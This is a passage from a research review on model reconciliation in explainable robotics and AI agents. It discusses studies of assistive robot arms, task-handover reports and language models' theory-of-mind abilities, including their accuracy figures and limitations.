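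The robot compares how much each feature varies across the demonstrations with how much it varies in simulations, both when the robot tries to control that feature and when it doesn't. It also uses a language model's estimate of which features are likely to matter. It then says, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations with this in mind. When it learns the reward, it weights each set of demonstrations more heavily for the features the person was attending to.

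Merker and colleagues tested this in simulation and with people teaching a real robot arm. People gave more informative demonstrations when told which feature the robot was unsure about than when they received no guidance or watched the robot. This is better evidence than a satisfaction score because it measures what people taught the robot. But in the study with people, the explanations always named the right feature by design, so the study doesn't show what happens when the robot misidentifies the feature it needs to learn about.

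## Can language models replace a written model of the person?

Nearly every method described so far needs an M^H that somebody has written down or learned from people's labels. In experiments, researchers could create one by altering the robot's model or deciding what to tell participants. Outside the laboratory, nobody has a written model of what a user believes about a robot. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, consider it unrealistic to expect users to provide one.

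A robot can sometimes manage with a much simpler model of the person. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) studies robots that choose their plans using explicitly stored beliefs and intentions. Its user model only lists, for each action, the actions a person would expect next. If the robot heads for the dishwasher when the person expects something else, it explains that the door is closed and that it is going to open it. But someone still has to write the lists, possibly different ones for each user. Language models might make this unnecessary, since the text they learn from contains a great deal about what people expect in a kitchen.

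### Working from the user's question

Besch and colleagues built their system for a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that helps people with severe motor impairments do everyday tasks. The user steers the arm, and the robot offers to complete actions such as grasping a cup. If it doesn't offer the action the user wants, the user can ask why. A language model then looks for the difference between what the question implies and the robot's records.

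The robot has a database of the object types it knows, a list of the objects it currently sees, and a graph that marks each action as available or blocked and lists any missing preconditions. The language model identifies the action and the object in the question, then goes through four checks until one explains the disagreement.

| Check | What the robot tells the user | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is the object in the database? | if not, that it doesn't know this kind of object | a toy pineapple |
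| Is the action available? | if so, that it can do it after all | grasping an apple |
| Does the robot see the object? | if not, that it hasn't found the object | a purple mug |
| Is the action blocked? | if so, which precondition is missing; if not, that it never learned the action | pouring before grasping the thermos; cutting an apple |

The language model mainly matches the user's words with stored objects, such as "greenish cup" with "green_mug". Most of the information about the user's beliefs comes from the question. Someone who asks why the robot can't grasp the green cup presumably thinks that the robot can see it and knows how to grasp it. The system looks for one false belief among these and doesn't need the rest of M^H.

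This only works once the user notices a problem and asks about it. The system can't predict that a plan will look odd, so it can't help the robot choose a more familiar one. It also couldn't explain why the Fetch tucks its arm, because it only handles questions about actions that seem unavailable. Besch and colleagues leave optimal plans and mismatched goals to future work.

Their system does let the user argue back, which the original account of model reconciliation allowed for but didn't develop. If the robot says that the microwave is closed and the user replies that it is open, the system corrects its records and updates the available actions. If the user insists that an object is there, the language model, which can process images, looks for it in the camera image and suggests how to move the wheelchair for a better view. If that fails, the user steers the arm to the object and the system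 adds it to its records. Teaching the robot a new skill or a new kind of object still requires an expert.

The user can overrule the robot, which makes sense when the user is sitting in front of the microwave. But the system accepts a correction even when the user is wrong, so the robot may try to reach into a closed microwave.

### How well the assistive robot explains itself

On the real robot, the experimenters asked the questions themselves, and the system answered all of them correctly. They also tested it on 40 recorded situations, running each one three times.

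| Task | Situations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Explain that an object is missing from the records | 13 | 100% |
| Explain which precondition is missing | 11 | 79% |
| Suggest how to find a missing object | 16 | 78% |

Many of the mistakes about preconditions came from the names in the robot's records. The robot stored a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes misread as an IKEA bag. A glossary of such names raised accuracy to 92 per cent. The test covered only 11 situations, so this was a gain of four or five correct answers out of 33.

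The accuracy figures average the marks given by one researcher and by the language model that produced the answers, although the two agreed closely. A model that saw only the camera picture and a general description of the robot did considerably worse on all three tasks, so access to the robot's records helps. The experiment doesn't show how well the system estimates users' beliefs, because it involved no users. Besch and colleagues propose a user study as the next step.

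### Handing a task to someone unknown

Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026), in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, argue that some systems shouldn't model the listener's beliefs. They study handovers, such as when a nurse finishes a shift. The next nurse may not have been chosen yet, may know a lot or very little, and can't answer questions before the report is due. Any model of that person's beliefs would be an unverifiable estimate, and judging the resulting report would require further assumptions.

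They reconcile two accounts of the task instead, an automatic log and the outgoing worker's notes. Their system works in five steps:

1. It turns both accounts into facts of the same form, such as "Lily is in room 1". A program does this for the log, and a language model first rewrites the notes as simple sentences.
2. It matches the facts, using a language model to work out who "someone in the west hall" might be.
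3. It labels each fact as confirmed, found in only one account, or in conflict, and keeps both versions of a conflicting fact.
4. It removes facts that are out of date. "Lily needs medicine" goes if the log shows that she received it later.
5. It groups the remaining facts by room and patient, and a language model writes the report.

To test this, 13 students spent ten minutes playing a game set on a simplified hospital floor. They fetched medicines and carried messages for five patients, with a memory puzzle halfway through as a distraction, and then wrote notes for a successor. The log left out all conversations, so only the notes could include what the patients had said. The researchers estimated how much searching each report would save the successor and how much effort its false statements would waste. These are the median scores with a small language model, GPT-4.1-mini:

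| Report | Effort saved | Effort wasted |
|---|---|---|
| Student's own notes | 159 | 136 |
| Log only | significantly less than with both accounts | 0 |
| Both accounts, five steps | 549 | 46 |
| Both accounts, one prompt | not significantly different from five steps | 180 |

Combining the accounts recovered more information than either contained alone, and the five steps wasted about a quarter as much effort as a single prompt. Most of the remaining errors came from the students' notes, where the log contained nothing to check them against. On a combined measure that weights false information three times as heavily as missing information, the log alone did better than the full system, with a median of 275 against 370 (lower is better). Bishop and colleagues picked that weight by hand and draw no conclusions from the measure. Still, whether the notes are worth including depends on how much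 harm a false statement does.

The advantage of the five steps disappeared with a stronger model, GPT-5.6-terra. A single prompt then had a median combined cost of 203, compared with 233 for the five steps, and produced no more misinformation. The paper's discussion still describes this comparison as untested. The better argument for the five steps is that someone can inspect the facts, their sources and the conflicts before anyone relies on the report, although the finished reports don't yet show readers this information.

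### Can a system do without a model of the listener?

The objection to modelling beliefs is convincing when nobody knows who the listener will be. But the handover study assumes an empty M^H. The researchers told the students to write for a person with no prior knowledge of the game, and scored the reports by the effort they saved someone with no information. A nurse who worked on the same ward yesterday has different needs, and may only want to know what has changed.

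The students also seem to have thought about their readers. On average, 35 per cent of the clauses in their notes contained advice or lessons from experience, for example that most patients want a reply to their messages. Bishop and colleagues interpret this as the students judging what a successor would lack even with a complete view of the current state. Bishop and colleagues' system leaves most of this material out, and including it does not raise a score.

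Human-aware planning can also handle some uncertainty about the listener, for example with an explanation that works for every set of beliefs on a list of possibilities. An estimate that nobody can verify in advance may still be testable later. If the system predicts that the next nurse won't know a storeroom is locked, researchers can watch whether the nurse tries the door. The handover study had no recipients, so it can't show whether reports written without a model of the reader serve real readers well.

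*The Theory of Mind Utility* (Gurney and Marsella, 2026) suggests a basis for such an estimate. In its formal account of how people reason about other minds, an observer infers someone's beliefs from what that person has encountered, in what order, and how credible each source was. A hospital records some of this, such as who worked which shift and who opened which notes.

Gurney and Marsella also give a rule for when to stop reasoning about another person. Going one level deeper is worthwhile only while the expected gain in confidence outweighs the effort. They suggest that there may be no reason to start if both parties have the same information. By this standard, modelling should be worthwhile for a known colleague who missed one shift, but much less so for a successor nobody has identified, because there is no history to work from. They have shown with a computer implementation that their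 definitions are consistent, but they haven't tested the theory on people or on handovers.

### Predicting what an observer will think

In explicable planning, a robot must predict, before the user has asked anything, whether a person would find its plan odd. It could describe the plan to a language model and ask for this prediction. In *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tested this idea on 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

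Researchers wrote 20 descriptions of robot behaviour and asked GPT-4 whether an observer would find the behaviour explicable, legible, predictable or, in some cases, designed to hide the robot's goal. They put the same questions to 100 people. GPT-4's answers matched people's more closely than they matched the researchers' answer key, and people generally agreed with its reasons.

Small changes to the descriptions then caused GPT-4 to fail. When the researchers added that the observer couldn't see the robot, the right answer became "can't say", but GPT-4 gave it in only one of the 20 cases. It also did worse when they added irrelevant information, such as a label on the robot reading "Not a Legible Agent". In a video version of one case, 15 of 20 people correctly answered "can't say" when the robot was blurred. GPT-4 also changed its answers when the researchers repeated a question ten times,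 but this is weak evidence because they had used its most random setting.

These results are for models that are now several generations old, but *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction*, a review from December 2025, still uses them to conclude that language models are not reliable at theory of mind.

Even a perfect score by a newer model wouldn't show that it could work out the observer's beliefs by itself, because some descriptions in the test included them. In one, the observer expects the robot to go down and then right, and doesn't know about the obstacles in the way. In such cases, the language model had the relevant part of M^H in plain English and only had to reason from it.

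*LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (2025) comes closer to testing this. Language models had to track two people's beliefs from a dialogue in which one directed the other's search. One kind of error was adding plausible beliefs that nothing in the dialogue supported. This would be a serious fault in an estimate of M^H, because if a robot's estimate wrongly includes the user knowing about a blocked corridor, the robot will leave out the fact that the user needs.

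Other errors may have less to do with beliefs. In a standard test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and has to rely on the label. Some language models have missed that if the bag is transparent, the person can see the popcorn. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) attributes many such errors to a poor model of the physical world rather than an inability to represent beliefs. A robot with either weakness would have much the same problem, because it has to model both the physical world and people's beliefs to predict what will surprise them. *Agentic Large Language Models*, an overview from October 2026, also leaves open whether tests designed for people measure the same ability in a machine.

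A correct estimate of the user's beliefs helps only if the agent uses it. *BASIS* (2026) tests agents on instructions that rest on incomplete, outdated or false beliefs. An agent may infer the user's beliefs correctly when asked about them, yet carry out the instruction as if it were complete. The tea robot, for example, might explain that its user thinks the good tea is within reach, then fetch the cheap tea without asking. Models did better when a single prompt told them to infer the user's mental state and apply it than when they did each step in a separate call. Designers therefore probably need to make the user's beliefs an explicit part of planning, even if a language model infers them.

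### When the agent has no written model either

If the agent is a language model, M^R may be missing as well as M^H. A language model that books travel, for example, doesn't normally derive its choices from a list of preconditions and costs. Without such a list, a system can't compute Γ(M^R) Δ Γ(M^H), check that a correction is true in the agent's model, or test whether the plan is optimal in the user's model after the correction.

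Users still form beliefs about these agents, and those beliefs can be wrong. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) cites research in which users of an information-seeking assistant expected it to follow fixed rules, although it chose its tools by probabilistic inference. There may be no simple fact, like "moving requires a tucked hand", that would correct such a belief. The closest true statement might be that the agent usually checks the calendar first, and even that could stop being true after the next update.

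One solution is to keep the written model and use the language model only to talk about it, as the assistive robot does. The robot's action graph determines which actions it offers, so a missing precondition in the graph is the actual reason an action is unavailable. This approach still needs a written model of the task, but not one of the user.

Another approach is to learn a model from the agent's behaviour. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) use only observed states and actions to fit a simple model of the agent's behaviour around the situation in question. A language model then turns this model into an explanation. People who read these explanations predicted the agent's next actions more accurately. The simple model could stand in for part of M^R, but it describes what the agent tends to do and may be wrong about unfamiliar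 situations.

The easiest source to obtain is the agent's own account of its reasons. A travel agent might say that it chose the morning flight because the afternoon one was full. The user can correct this if it is wrong, but the agent may have chosen the flight for some other reason.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a test that could help here. People guess how a language model will answer a follow-up question, first without an explanation and then with one. If explanations improve the guesses, they contain information about the model's behaviour. One could also repeat the travel agent's task with seats available on the afternoon flight, much as *RewardExplainer* checks explanations by editing answers. If the agent still books the morning flight, the lack of afternoon seats was probably not the deciding reason.

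Passing this test would support only one reason. Model reconciliation needs enough of the task model to work out what the agent would do after any correction, and a few sentences about a flight don't provide that. A designer could instead have the language model write the whole task in a formal language and let a conventional planner choose the actions. The written model would then be M^R by construction, so the existing algorithms would apply. But the agent could consider only what the formal language can express, which may be enough for booking a flight but probably not for writing a tactful email.
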